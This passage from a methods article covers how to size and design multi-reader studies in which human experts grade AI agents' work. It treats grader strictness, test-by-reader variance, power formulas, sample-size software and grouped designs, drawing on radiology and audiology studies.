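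Reviewer A scored work throughout the period, while Reviewer B, who was stricter, joined partway through. As a result, the average score stayed flat, though it rose by about 0.1 standard deviations a month after adjusting for who did the scoring. Differences in strictness don't cancel when the mix of graders changes between conditions, so designs that divide up the grading need graders to overlap on some of the work.

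The difference in strictness between the two reviewers also depended on what they were judging. Reviewer B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A on the agent's delays in replying but only 0.13 harsher on the structure of the conversation. The two agreed closely on whether the video froze. B was more lenient on the most serious faults, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings compared with A's 5.0%.

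In use B, if one agent is slow and the other freezes, a reviewer who is strict only about delays will favour the one that freezes. Strictness about one kind of fault therefore causes test-by-reader interaction, even in a fully crossed study.

The batches give a rough estimate of that interaction under very similar conditions, since each batch shows the same agent a few weeks later. The gap between the reviewers ranged from −0.53 to −0.90 standard deviations over the nine batches they split. After removing the variation expected from sampling, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which implies a var(T*R) of about 0.006 (own arithmetic). The reviewers' average scores were far apart, but the gap barely changed from batch to batch. The estimate comes from only two people at the same firm, using the same rubric, so graders recruited from outside could vary more.

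### Four audiologists

The best available evidence on whether some graders favour one condition more than others do comes from Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*. An AI system and 17 practising audiologists held text consultations with simulated patients, with one AI and one human consultation for each of 58 cases. Four raters, some of whom had also held consultations, scored them on a five-point scale without knowing which were the AI's. Two raters scored each consultation, and no rater scored their own.

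| Rater | Cases | AI's mean score | Human's mean score | AI minus human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 4.81 | 3.62 | +1.19 | 0.85 to 1.53 |
| 2 | 30 | 4.01 | 3.37 | +0.64 | 0.45 to 0.82 |
| 3 | 26 | 4.77 | 2.43 | +2.34 | 2.05 to 2.64 |
| 4 | 31 | 3.74 | 2.37 | +1.38 | 1.14 to 1.61 |

Rater 4 scored both the AI and the human consultations more than a point lower than Rater 1 did, but the gap between AI and human scores differed by only 0.19 between the two raters, because Rater 4's strictness largely cancelled out. Raters 1 and 3 gave the AI almost the same average score, but Rater 3 scored the human audiologists 1.2 points lower than Rater 1 did, so they disagree about how much better the AI was.

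The four differences have a variance of 0.50. Some of that is sampling noise, because each rater saw only 26 to 31 cases. The published intervals imply that this noise has an average variance of 0.017, about 3% of the total, so the choice of cases explains almost none of the range from +0.64 to +2.34. The remaining 0.485 estimates the variance of the raters' true differences, and var(T*R) is half of that, about 0.24 (own arithmetic).

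The choice of raters adds far more uncertainty. With only four raters, a 95% interval for var(T*R) runs from about 0.08 to 3.5 (own arithmetic). The estimate also depends heavily on Rater 3, who scored only Chinese consultations. Without Rater 3, it falls to 0.07, and sampling noise accounts for 11% of the spread. Li and colleagues note that Rater 3 may have been unusually severe, or may have noticed faults as a native speaker that the others missed, and that they cannot distinguish these explanations with their study design.

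Some of the spread may reflect how raters use the scale. Rater 2's average difference was about half of Rater 1's, but Rater 2's differences also varied about half as much from case to case, so Rater 2 may have used a narrower part of the scale. The raters would have looked more alike if they had only chosen the better consultation, since they preferred the AI in 25 of 28, 25 of 30, 26 of 26 and 31 of 31 cases. An estimate of var(T*R) therefore applies only to the figure of merit used to compute it.

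Li and colleagues report an average difference of 1.35 in the AI's favor, with an interval of 1.15 to 1.54 and a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰, but their analysis treats the four raters as fixed. A paired t-test on the four raters' differences, which estimates the difference other raters would find in similar consultations, gives an interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.03 (own arithmetic). The AI is still rated higher, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

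With each rater dropped in turn, the average stayed between 1.10 and 1.60. This shows that no one rater produced the result, but it is weak evidence of how a fifth rater would grade, because every version reuses the same few people.

The raters' reliability was reported as moderate, with an ICC of 0.57. But this ICC covers the AI's and the humans' consultations together, and by my own calculation the gap between the two groups makes up about 60% of the variation in those scores. Raters who agreed only that the AI was better, and not on how much better, would still get a respectable ICC.

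### Ranges a planner can defend

A variance of 0.24 on a five-point scale cannot be compared directly with one of 0.0002 for an AUC. A break-even number of episodes can put them on the same footing. It is the number at which a grader's lasting taste for one condition adds as much uncertainty to that grader's gain as the choice of episodes does:

break-even episodes = c × [var(error) − Cov1] / var(T*R).

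Here c is the number of episodes in the study that supplied the estimates. With Van Dyke's data, the break-even number is 114 × 0.00045568 / 0.00020040, or about 260 patients. It is about 130 recordings for the interview agent, and 1 to 4 consultations for the audiology study, depending on whether Rater 3 is included (own arithmetic). Beyond the break-even number, extra episodes improve the precision of each grader's gain less and less, and the money is better spent on new graders.

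The second row of the next table gives the fraction of a grader's episode noise that other graders share. For the audiology study, I could estimate this fraction only roughly, because the published tables give only summaries. I compared the variation in single raters' differences with the variation in the two-rater averages.

| Quantity | Radiology | Agent grading |
|---|---|---|
| Cov1 / var(error) | 0.35 to 0.59 | No published value |
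| (Cov2 − Cov3) / [var(error) − Cov1] | Near 0 in the 20 studies, 0.23 in Van Dyke's | About 0.5 to 0.75 in the audiology study |
| Break-even episodes | About 260 in Van Dyke's study | About 130 for the interview agent, 1 to 4 for the audiologists |

The break-even number varies widely, which makes some sense because graders have more room to form a preference for one side when the two sides differ more. The interview reviewers compared an agent with slightly different versions of itself, while the audiologists compared an AI with people, whose consultations differed from the AI's in almost every way. An evaluator comparing two releases of one agent, or two layouts of a grading screen, can defend a break-even number of about 100, but 5 is safer for comparing an agent with a human professional.

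Two rival companies' agents probably fall in between, but no study reports the figure. Until one does, an evaluator could choose a number of graders that is large enough whether the figure is 10 or 100. For use A, radiology's correlations are the only ones available. For use B, shared noise should make up at least half of the total, unless each grader sees separate runs.

### What a pilot should publish

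A pilot can replace these guesses only if several graders judge the same episodes under both conditions. Otherwise the planners have to assume a value for Cov1. Even with that design, a pilot with four graders would estimate var(T*R) as loosely as the four audiologists did. With ten graders, the 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to three times it (own arithmetic). A single team will rarely pay for ten experts just to plan a study, so the estimates will improve mainly if several teams pool their pilots.

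Pooling requires more than an agreement rate. A pilot should publish:

- every rating, with codes for the grader, task, run and condition, and the time it took
- each grader's figure of merit under each condition
- var(T*R), var(error), Cov1, Cov2 and Cov3, together with the number of episodes behind them
- how the team recruited and trained its graders.

The ratings matter most because other researchers can recalculate everything else from them, even for a figure of merit the original team did not consider. The audiology study's published tables gave every rater's average for each condition, which was enough for a rough estimate of var(T*R). Neither *GDPval* nor *Remote Labor Index* reports results by grader, so a planner can learn very little from them about how much the next expert would differ, even though experts spent thousands of hours on them.

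## Sample size: how many graders and how many episodes

Once an evaluator has estimates or guesses for var(T*R) and the error terms, they can decide how large the study should be. The usual aim is a power of at least 80%, where power is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Hillis and Schartz give the calculation for the Obuchowski–Rockette test, and it also works for the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz test.

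### From an effect size to a power

The calculation begins with the noncentrality parameter λ, which measures how far the true difference stands out from the noise:

λ = (r d² / 2) / {var(T*R) + (c*/c) × [var(error) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]}.

Here d is the true difference between the two conditions, r the planned number of readers, c the planned number of cases, and c* the number of cases in the study that supplied the estimates. λ is also the square of the ratio of d to its standard error (own derivation), so a λ of 9 means that d is three standard errors.

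The factor c*/c shrinks the error terms as the study adds cases, but leaves var(T*R) unchanged.

The degrees of freedom are those of Hillis's test, with expected values in place of the mean squares:

df₂ = (r − 1) × (A / B)²

- A = var(T*R) + (c*/c) × [var(error) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]
- B = var(T*R) + (c*/c) × [var(error) − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3)].

If the two tests are equal, the F statistic follows the ordinary F distribution with 1 and df₂ degrees of freedom. If they differ by d, it follows a noncentral F distribution, which shifts towards higher values as λ increases. Power is the probability that a draw from the noncentral distribution exceeds the critical value of the ordinary one. In R, this is `1 - pf(qf(0.95, 1, df2), 1, df2, lambda)`.

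Hillis and Schartz work through a study with seven readers, 148 cases and a difference of 0.05 in AUC, using the estimates from Van Dyke's 114 patients:

1. The numerator of λ is 7 × 0.05² / 2 = 0.00875.
2. The error terms come to 0.00045568 + 6 × 0.00010504 = 0.00108592. Multiplying by 114/148 gives 0.00083645.
3. Adding var(T*R), which is 0.00020040, gives A = 0.00103685, so λ = 8.439.
4. B is 0.00047049, so df₂ = 6 × (0.00103685 / 0.00047049)² = 29.14.
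5. The critical value of F is 4.18, and the noncentral F exceeds it with probability 0.802.

The same study has a power of 0.899 if its conclusion covers only the seven readers, and 0.945 if it covers only the 148 cases.

Having few readers lowers λ and also raises the λ that the study needs. *MRMCsamplesize* (Robert, Sathyamurthy and Putha, 2023) lists the λ required for 80% power when df₂ is r − 1, its lowest possible value. The required λ is 18.12 with four readers, 12.36 with six, 9.92 with ten and 8.72 with twenty.

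### Readers against cases in Van Dyke's study

Hillis and Schartz used their program to calculate how many cases a study would need, for each number of readers, to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05. The table adds the total hours if each reading took one hour, as grading an agent's work might. I calculated the hours and the row for four readers.

| Readers | Cases needed | Total hours | Hours per reader |
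|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | More than 2,000 | – | – |
| 4 | About 360 | About 2,900 | About 720 |
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 | 426 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 | 340 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 | 296 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 | 268 |

The total grading work is nearly the same with five graders as with eight, so other considerations should decide the number. Five graders would each work for more than ten weeks and eight for less than seven, which could determine whether anyone accepts the job. Five graders would also need 79 more episodes, each with a reference standard. The expert panel in Sun and colleagues' study spent about 47 minutes labelling each episode, and at that rate the extra episodes would take another 62 hours. Using eight graders instead would mean recruiting and training three more people.

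Hillis and Schartz's program searched up to 2,000 cases without finding a number that gave three readers the target power. By my own calculation, no number of cases would be enough, because the power for three readers peaks at about 0.64.

The scope of the conclusion also affects the size of the study, and the number of readers determines which scope needs the fewest cases. With five readers, the 213 cases fall to 166 if the conclusion covers only the study's cases, and to the 126 mentioned earlier if it covers only the study's readers. *Sample size estimation*, a chapter of Chakraborty's online textbook, sizes a study with ten readers and a difference of 0.044. That study needs 163 cases if the conclusion generalizes to both readers and cases, 133 if it covers only the study's readers, and 53 if it covers only the study's cases. Ten readers already average out most of the variation between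 readers, so ignoring that variation reduces the number of cases only a little.

The figures for fixed cases are probably too high because they depend on each reader's own inconsistency, and Hillis and Schartz can give only an upper limit for that without repeat readings.

### Guessing the inputs without a pilot

Hillis and Schartz prefer estimates from a pilot or a similar study, but they accept guesses for a ballpark figure. When the figure of merit is AUC, a formula by Obuchowski gives the error variance:

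var(error) = (0.0099 / n₁) × exp(−a²/2) × [5a² + 8 + (a² + 8) / R], with a = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC).

Here n₁ is the number of diseased cases, R is the number of healthy cases per diseased case, and AUC is the average over both tests. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve; for example, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84. Readers can check their code against an example from Hillis and Schartz, in which an AUC of 0.85 with 100 diseased and 100 healthy cases gives 0.000977. Any n₁ works as long as c* in the power formula is the matching total number of cases.

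For Van Dyke's study the formula gives a variance of 0.00109, 36% above the 0.00080 estimated from the data. Overestimating the variance makes the study larger than necessary. Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, warns that sample sizes for AUC are very sensitive to the assumed variance, so it is worth trying more than one value.

If the figure of merit is sensitivity (Se), Robert and colleagues use the variance of a proportion, Se × (1 − Se) / n₁, where n₁ corresponds to the number of flawed episodes. The same formula applies to the share of correct verdicts, with that share in place of Se and the total number of episodes in place of n₁.

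For var(T*R), the planner guesses how widely readers' true gains vary. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the range that covers the middle 95% of readers is

95% range = 3.92 × √(2 var(T*R)).

A range of 0.05 corresponds to a var(T*R) of 0.00008, a range of 0.10 to 0.00033, and a range of 0.15 to 0.00073. The range measures how much graders' gains differ, which can be small even when their skill varies widely. For example, graders with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.95 could all gain about the same from an AI assistant.

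Robert and colleagues start instead from the gap in accuracy between the best and worst reader, which planners find easier to guess. They convert the gap to a variance and multiply it by 1 − r_b, where r_b is the correlation between readers' accuracy under the two conditions, usually set at 0.8. A gap of 0.10 among ten readers gives a standard deviation of 0.032 and a var(T*R) of about 0.0002 (own arithmetic). The 0.8 is a radiology convention that nobody has checked for graders of agent work.

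The remaining inputs are the error correlation r1 = Cov1 / var(error) and the difference r2 − r3 = (Cov2 − Cov3) / var(error). A low r1 and a high r2 − r3 are the cautious choices. In Hillis and Schartz's example, a hypothetical researcher assumes an r1 of 0.35, an r2 − r3 of 0.05, an AUC of 0.85, a var(T*R) of 0.0001 and equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases. She finds that six readers need 172 cases to detect an AUC difference of 0.06.

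### An agent study of use A

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI assistant helps experts tell flawed episodes from sound ones. No pilot exists, so the evaluator assumes:

- an average AUC of 0.80 over the two conditions, with half of the episodes flawed
- r1 = 0.40 and r2 − r3 = 0.05, close to the values from radiology
- var(T*R) = 0.00073, so that if the average gain is 0.10, 95% of graders gain between 0.025 and 0.175
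- a difference of 0.10 that the study should detect, with six graders.

Six graders need at least 88 episodes, 44 of them flawed, to reach 80% power. Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.8416, so a is 1.190 and var(error) is 0.002715. Multiplying var(error) by (1 − 0.40 + 5 × 0.05) gives 0.002308, and adding var(T*R) gives a denominator of 0.003038. The numerator is 6 × 0.10² / 2 = 0.03, so λ is 9.88. The degrees of freedom are 5 × (0.003038 / 0.002223)² = 9.3, and the power is 0.802. With 87 episodes, the power is 0.799. Each grader judges every episode twice, so at an hour per grading the study takes 1,056 hours, or 176 per grader (own arithmetic throughout).

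Other numbers of graders need the following, by the same arithmetic:

| Graders | Episodes needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough | – |
| 4 | About 270 | About 2,150 |
| 5 | About 125 | About 1,250 |
| 6 | 88 | 1,056 |
| 8 | About 60 | About 960 |
| 10 | About 50 | About 1,000 |

Moving from four graders to six halves the grading time. Beyond eight, extra graders save no more time, and the formulas become less reliable with 50 episodes or fewer. *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians*, a study of a program that helps physicians read brain scans, planned for a similar size, with ten readers and 54 cases to detect a difference of 0.095.

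Three graders cannot reach 80% power with any number of episodes, because adding episodes reduces only part of the noise. Their power is about 0.39 with 100 episodes and 0.62 with 1,000. With unlimited episodes, the error terms vanish and λ stops rising at 3 × 0.10² / 2 / 0.00073 = 20.5. But the degrees of freedom fall to 2, so F must exceed 18.5 to be significant, and power levels off at about 0.65. An evaluator who can recruit only three experts should either limit the conclusion to those three or look for a larger effect.

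The answer of 88 depends heavily on the guesses. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps six graders (own arithmetic).

| Assumption changed | Episodes needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 1,056 |
| Average AUC of 0.75 | 100 | 1,200 |
| r2 − r3 of 0.13, as in Van Dyke's data | About 110 | About 1,300 |
| var(T*R) of 0.0014 | About 140 | About 1,700 |
| Difference of 0.08 | About 175 | About 2,100 |
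| Difference of 0.05 | No number is enough | – |

A var(T*R) of 0.0014 is not pessimistic, because it corresponds to a break-even number of about 100 episodes, which seemed defensible earlier for comparing two similar ways of grading. A value of 0.00073 corresponds to nearly 200. A cautious evaluator would therefore budget for about 140 episodes or use eight graders.

In the last row, where the difference is 0.05, six graders cannot exceed a power of about 0.73, however many episodes they grade. Eight graders could reach the target power with roughly 800 episodes and 13,000 hours of grading, and twelve could reach it with about 270 episodes and 6,500 hours. At an hour per grading, a fully crossed study probably takes too many hours to confirm a small improvement in how experts grade.

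### Mean ratings in use B

The power formula also works for mean ratings. The invented study of four graders and 20 tasks in the section on figures of merit had a standard error of 0.55 points on a ten-point scale. With about 18 degrees of freedom, λ must be about 8.8 for 80% power, which corresponds to a difference of about three standard errors. The study, with 160 gradings, could therefore detect a difference of 1.6 points between the two agents with 80% power. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce this to 1.4 points (own arithmetic).

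Comparing designs by their standard errors alone can mislead. Giving each grader a separate run of each agent lowers the standard error from 0.55 to 0.46, but it also lowers the degrees of freedom from about 18 to 6, because more of the noise shows up as disagreement between the four graders. As a result, the detectable difference falls only from 1.64 to 1.58 points. The true improvement is probably somewhat larger, because the figure of 18 degrees of freedom assumes that the variation among tasks is known exactly, even though there are only 20 tasks.

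### Which difference to plan for

Hillis and Schartz advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If the resulting study is too expensive, the researcher can raise the difference or lower the power and recalculate, knowing that the study may then miss smaller differences that still matter. For a grading assistant, the smallest difference that matters might be the gain that covers its cost, or the number of extra flawed episodes graders would have to catch before anyone would change the process.

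Some researchers, including Chakraborty in a chapter on sample size, plan for the difference they saw in the pilot. The chapter also gives a "best-case" version that adds two standard errors to the observed difference. For Van Dyke's data the best case would be about 0.088, twice the observed 0.044. λ is proportional to the square of d, so if the true difference were 0.044, a study planned for 0.088 would have only a quarter of the planned λ. Planning for the observed difference is also risky, because evaluators are more likely to follow up a pilot that happened to find a large difference. Hillis and Schartz would use the observed difference only when nobody can say what size of difference matters.

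After the study, they recommend reporting a 95% interval for the difference, because a significance test alone can leave the reader unable to interpret a null result. Van Dyke's interval runs from just below zero to 0.088, so if a difference of 0.08 would matter to clinicians, the study neither establishes nor rules out a difference that large. The purpose of a large sample is to narrow the interval enough that even a null result is informative.

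### How little a small pilot can tell

A pilot with a few readers seems a better basis than guesswork. Chakraborty (2010), in *Prediction accuracy of a sample-size estimation method for ROC studies*, tested this approach on 2,000 simulated pilots, each with five readers and 100 cases, using an earlier pseudovalue version of the sample-size calculation. For each pilot, he calculated how many cases ten readers would need to detect a difference of 0.06, then looked up the true power of that plan. He counted a plan as accurate if its true power was between 75% and 90%.

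Chakraborty ran the simulation under two sets of conditions. The results here are for conclusions that cover both readers and cases.

| | Readers alike, cases varied | Readers varied, cases alike |
|---|---|---|
| Cases truly needed | 162 | 190 |
| Median number recommended | 225 | 159 |
| Accurate plans | 38% | 26% |
| Plans that hit the limit of 2,000 cases | 13% | 39% |

Most of the trouble came from var(T*R). When he treated readers as fixed, which removes it from the formula, accuracy rose to about 50% and no plan hit the limit. Pilots with 15 readers raised the accuracy for both populations only to 48% and 36%, and published full-scale studies have a median of only six readers. In his textbook chapter, Chakraborty explains that the pseudovalue formula multiplies the estimate of var(T*R), along with any error in it, by the number of cases.

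Van Dyke's data show the same weakness. Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum (2011), in *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods*, analysed them with AUCs from fitted curves instead of the empirical AUC, and the estimate of var(T*R) came out negative. They suggest replacing a negative estimate with a value that reflects how far apart two readers' gains could plausibly be. The choice matters a great deal when there are few readers:

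| Readers | Cases if var(T*R) = 0 | Cases if var(T*R) = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 559 | 1,898 |
| 5 | 266 | 330 |
| 10 | 162 | 174 |

Both columns are for detecting a difference of 0.05. With the empirical AUC, data from the same five radiologists and patients imply that three readers could never be enough. With ten readers, even a poor guess changes the planned number of cases by only 12.

An evaluator of agents could therefore use a small pilot to estimate what it measures reasonably well, such as the time per grading, the average AUC and the rough size of the error variance. For var(T*R), it is safer to try several plausible values than to rely on the pilot's estimate. Using more graders than the number that minimizes total hours also protects the plan against a wrong guess. In the agent example, going from six graders to ten added no hours. Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum add that the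 pilot's conditions, cases and readers should resemble those of the planned study, so a pilot in which an evaluator's colleagues grade easy tasks is a poor guide to how outside experts will grade hard ones.

### Showing that a cheaper way is not much worse

Some changes to grading are meant to save time rather than improve accuracy. For example, a summary of each episode might halve grading time, and the evaluator then needs to know whether graders who use it are nearly as accurate as those who don't. A non-significant difference in accuracy does not show this, because a study with too few graders would nearly always fail to find a significant difference.

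The null hypothesis in a non-inferiority test is that the new test is worse than the standard one by at least a margin M, not that the two are equally good. Researchers choose M as the largest loss they would accept. They reject the null hypothesis, and call the new test non-inferior, if the whole 95% interval for the standard test's advantage lies below M. This is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

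The same formula gives the sample size when d is replaced by the new test's true advantage plus the margin M. Hillis and Schartz use an advantage of 0.02 and a margin of 0.03, which add up to 0.05 and give the same case numbers as the Van Dyke table above. If the two conditions are truly equal, M alone replaces d.

In the agent example, showing that summaries lower AUC by less than 0.10 would take six graders and 88 episodes if the summaries truly cause no loss. But a margin of 0.10 is generous, because a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes a third of the graders' skill above guessing. A margin of 0.05 would be easier to defend, but six graders could not show this with 80% power, however many episodes they graded. If the summaries cause even a small true loss, the study has to be larger still. Evaluators should fix the margin, like the scope, before they see any data.

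### What the software does and assumes

All of the main programs are free.

| Tool | Analyses a study | Sizes a study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa sample-size program | No, a companion program does | Yes, from a pilot or guesses | Two tests only; keeps the pilot's mix of cases |
| iMRMC | Yes | Yes, in the Java version | The figure of merit must be a U-statistic |
| MRMCaov | Yes | No | Its estimates need another tool for planning |
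| RJafroc | Yes, including free-response data | Yes | Needs a pilot or variance components |
| MRMCsamplesize | No | Yes, from guesses | AUC or sensitivity, fully crossed, two tests |

The University of Iowa's program, written by Hillis and Schartz, takes the inputs step by step and accepts results from either analysis. It covers all three scopes and non-inferiority tests, and can calculate sample sizes for four designs besides the fully crossed one. It keeps the pilot's ratio of diseased to healthy cases, so the 213 cases for Van Dyke's five readers would be 84 patients with a dissection and 129 without. An evaluator whose pilot had few flawed episodes would need to adjust the inputs first. *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer* used the program with pilot data to choose 16 readers and 100 slides, for more than 90% power.

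iMRMC, the software for Gallas's method, needs no such adjustment. Robert and colleagues noted in 2023 that the R package of the same name analyses data but does not size studies, which only the Java program does. They said the same of MRMCaov, an R package for analysis. According to *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, it compares ROC measures when readers or cases are a random sample from a larger population. An evaluator could estimate the variance components with MRMCaov and enter them in the Iowa program.

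Chakraborty's RJafroc is the natural choice for studies in which graders mark the location of each flaw. The sample code in his chapter takes the degrees of freedom from the pilot's mean squares, which gives a power of 0.79 for ten readers and 163 cases. Recalculating the degrees of freedom for the planned study, as Hillis and Schartz do, gives 0.80 (my calculation). The difference is small here but could grow if the planned study has many more cases than the pilot.

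MRMCsamplesize is for planners who have no pilot. Its developers work at Qure.ai, a company that makes AI for medical imaging, and describe it in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They compared its output with published tables for 162 designs and found moderate differences in 11, most of which had four readers. By default it assumes that r2 equals r3, which is doubtful in use B because luck affects agents' runs.

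A more serious problem for agent studies is how MRMCsamplesize treats a grader's inconsistency. The planner guesses how far a reader's AUC would move if the reader judged the same cases again, and the package adds the resulting variance to the noise in full, however many cases the study has. In Robert and colleagues' example, with 20 readers and 436 scans, a guess of 0.05 produces about two thirds of the noise. With the same guess in the agent example, six graders could never reach 80% power, however many episodes they graded, whereas the Iowa formula gives 88 episodes (own arithmetic). Much of a grader's inconsistency is slips on individual episodes, which average out as episodes are added, so the Iowa treatment seems more realistic. Anyone who uses the package should test how much the answer changes when this guess is close to zero.

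The package can adjust the sample size for cases with several findings. If flawed episodes contain s flaws on average, and ICC is the correlation between a grader's success on flaws in the same episode, the study needs [1 + ICC × (s − 1)] / s times as many flawed episodes as it would with one flaw in each. With two flaws per episode and a correlation of 0.5, it needs three quarters as many. This reduction applies only if graders get credit for locating each flaw. *Sample size tables for computer-aided detection studies* (2011) gives sample sizes for such designs, using inputs from two large radiology studies.

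Published studies don't always choose their sample sizes to suit the comparison they make. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* had 17 readers and 500 cases, and justified the number of cases by the width of the interval for a single reader's AUC. That width reflects how precisely the study can measure one radiologist's performance, but not whether it has enough radiologists to show that AI helps them in general. A plan for an agent study should state d, var(T*R), the error terms and the scope, so that others can repeat the calculation when better estimates appear.

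## Designs that give each grader fewer episodes

The six-grader plan for testing an AI assistant required 176 hours from each grader, and few experts will agree to that. Hillis and Schartz describe four other designs, and their program can calculate the sample size for each from the variance estimates of a crossed pilot.

### Four departures from the crossed design

| Design | Who judges what | Covariances that vanish | Agent studies that need or suit it |
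|---|---|---|---|
| Different readers per test | Each grader works under one condition only, and both sets of graders judge the same episodes | Cov1 | Generalists against specialists, or graders trained on only one tool |
| Different cases per test | Every grader works under both conditions, but on different episodes | Cov1 and Cov3 | Two agents in live use, when each customer's request went to only one of them |
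| Different cases per reader | Each grader has a private set of episodes and judges it under both conditions | Cov2 and Cov3 | Plentiful episodes whose truth is cheap to establish |
| Groups of readers with their own cases | Within a group, everyone judges everything under both conditions | None within a group, all between groups | Long gradings, or tasks from several professions |

The covariances come from shared cases, so two figures of merit based on entirely different cases have independent errors. Cov1 drops out of the first design because it describes one reader working under two tests, and in that design each reader works under only one.

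Hillis and Schartz say that researchers use the first two designs out of necessity, not to reduce the number of readings. Some diagnostic tests can't both be given to the same patient, for example because both are invasive or involve a high dose of radiation. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI* combined a crossed comparison with one that used different readers. Four readers judged the same cases on both ordinary and contrast-enhanced mammograms, and four others read the magnetic resonance images.

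Using different readers for each test takes more readers and more readings than a crossed study, in which every reader uses both tests. With Van Dyke's variances and a true AUC difference of 0.05, ten readers per test and 135 cases give a power of 0.801, for a total of 20 readers and 2,700 readings. A crossed study reaches the same power with eight readers and 134 cases, or 2,144 readings. But at an hour per reading, each of the 20 readers would work for 135 hours and each of the eight for 268 (own arithmetic). An evaluator who can find many graders but get only a little of each one's time might therefore still accept the less efficient design.

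For mean ratings the penalty can be much larger, because a grader's strictness no longer cancels when each agent has its own graders. Suppose six graders judge two agents' work on 90 tasks, with the variances from the earlier invented study: 0.2 for test-by-reader interaction, 1.8 for test-by-case interaction including luck, and 1.0 for the remainder. The crossed design has a standard error of 0.33 points on the ten-point scale. If each agent had its own six graders, and graders' strictness had a variance of 1, the standard error would double to 0.67. If each agent instead had its own 90 tasks, and the tasks' difficulty also had a variance of 1, it would rise only to 0.36, because difficulty is averaged over 90 tasks and strictness over only six graders (own arithmetic, ignoring any tendency of particular graders to be generous on particular tasks).

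If the interview agent's two reviewers had each judged a different agent, the difference in their strictness would have looked like a difference in quality between the agents.

In use A, an evaluator may want graders to see each episode only once, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants did. If every grader has the assistant for the same half of the episodes, a difference in difficulty between the halves could make the assistant look better or worse than it is. The evaluator can instead have half of the graders use the assistant on the first half of the episodes only, and the other graders use it on the second half only. Averaging over all graders then cancels the difference in difficulty. For measures that are averages over episodes, such as the share of correct verdicts, this design halves the number of gradings but doubles the three-way term's contribution to the variance. Particular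 graders' success with particular episodes also no longer cancels (own derivation).

### What grouping costs

Groups of graders with their own tasks save time without giving up the comparison each grader makes between the conditions. For mean ratings, the crossed study's variance is

2 × [var(T*R) / r + var(T*C) / c + var(T*R*C) / (r × c)].

Now divide the r graders and c tasks into G equal groups. Each group has r / G graders and c / G tasks, so the difference between conditions that it finds has a variance of

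2 × [G × var(T*R) / r + G × var(T*C) / c + G² × var(T*R*C) / (r × c)].

The study's result is the average of the G group differences. They are independent because the groups share neither graders nor tasks, so averaging divides the variance by G:

2 × [var(T*R) / r + var(T*C) / c + G × var(T*R*C) / (r × c)].

Only the three-way term grows, by a factor of G, while each grader's load and the total number of gradings fall by the same factor. The study still has r graders and c tasks, so each grader's taste and each task's peculiarities average out as before.

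The results below are for the same variances, six graders and 90 tasks. Each task takes two one-hour gradings, one per agent (own arithmetic).

| Design | Tasks per grader | Hours per grader | Total hours | Standard error | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 graders, crossed (G = 1) | 90 | 180 | 1,080 | 0.332 | 1.01 |
| 6 graders, two groups of three (G = 2) | 45 | 90 | 540 | 0.338 | 1.06 |
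| 6 graders, three groups of two (G = 3) | 30 | 60 | 360 | 0.343 | 1.13 |
| 12 graders, four groups of three (G = 4) | 22 or 23 | About 45 | 540 | 0.284 | 0.82 |

Using three groups cuts the grading hours to a third and raises the standard error by 3%. The detectable difference rises more, by about 11%, because the analysis estimates the spread between graders within each group and so loses a degree of freedom for every extra group. The design in the last row, with twelve graders in four groups, is the most attractive. It would take half as much grading in total as the crossed design with six graders and could detect a smaller difference, because doubling the graders halves the contribution of var(T*R). However, the evaluator would have to recruit and train six more experts.

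Grouping is this cheap only when the three-way term is a small part of the variance. The equivalent term for AUC is var(error) − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3), the part of a grader's noise that other graders do not share, and it too grows by a factor of G (own derivation). With six graders and 90 cases, the variance of the difference would rise by these amounts (own arithmetic):

| Source of the variances | Share of episode noise common to all graders | Two groups | Three groups |
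|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ratings of two agents | 0.64 | +3% | +7% |
| Van Dyke's radiologists | 0.23 | +31% | +62% |
| The earlier plan for testing an AI assistant | 0.08 | +49% | +98% |

If graders' errors have little in common, a second opinion on an episode is nearly as informative as a first opinion on a new one, so removing second opinions loses a lot of information. To keep 80% power in the AI-assistant plan, two groups of three graders would need roughly 180 episodes instead of 88. Each grader would still work about 180 hours, but the evaluator would have to establish the truth for about twice as many episodes. Grouping therefore suits use B better than a small study of use A, because in use B luck in the agents' runs affects everyone who judges them.

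### Split-plot studies in radiology

Radiologists usually call grouped designs "split-plot", a term from agricultural experiments. Obuchowski (2009), in *Reducing the Number of Reader Interpretations in MRMC Studies*, worked out how many readings two or three groups would need to match the power of a crossed study with 20 readers and 200 cases.

| Gap between the Cov2 and Cov3 correlations | Crossed: readings / cases | Two groups: readings / cases | Three groups: readings / cases |
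|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 / 200 | 6,880 / 344 | 6,480 / 486 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 / 200 | 5,280 / 264 | 4,400 / 330 |
| 0.10 | 8,000 / 200 | 4,720 / 236 | 3,600 / 270 |

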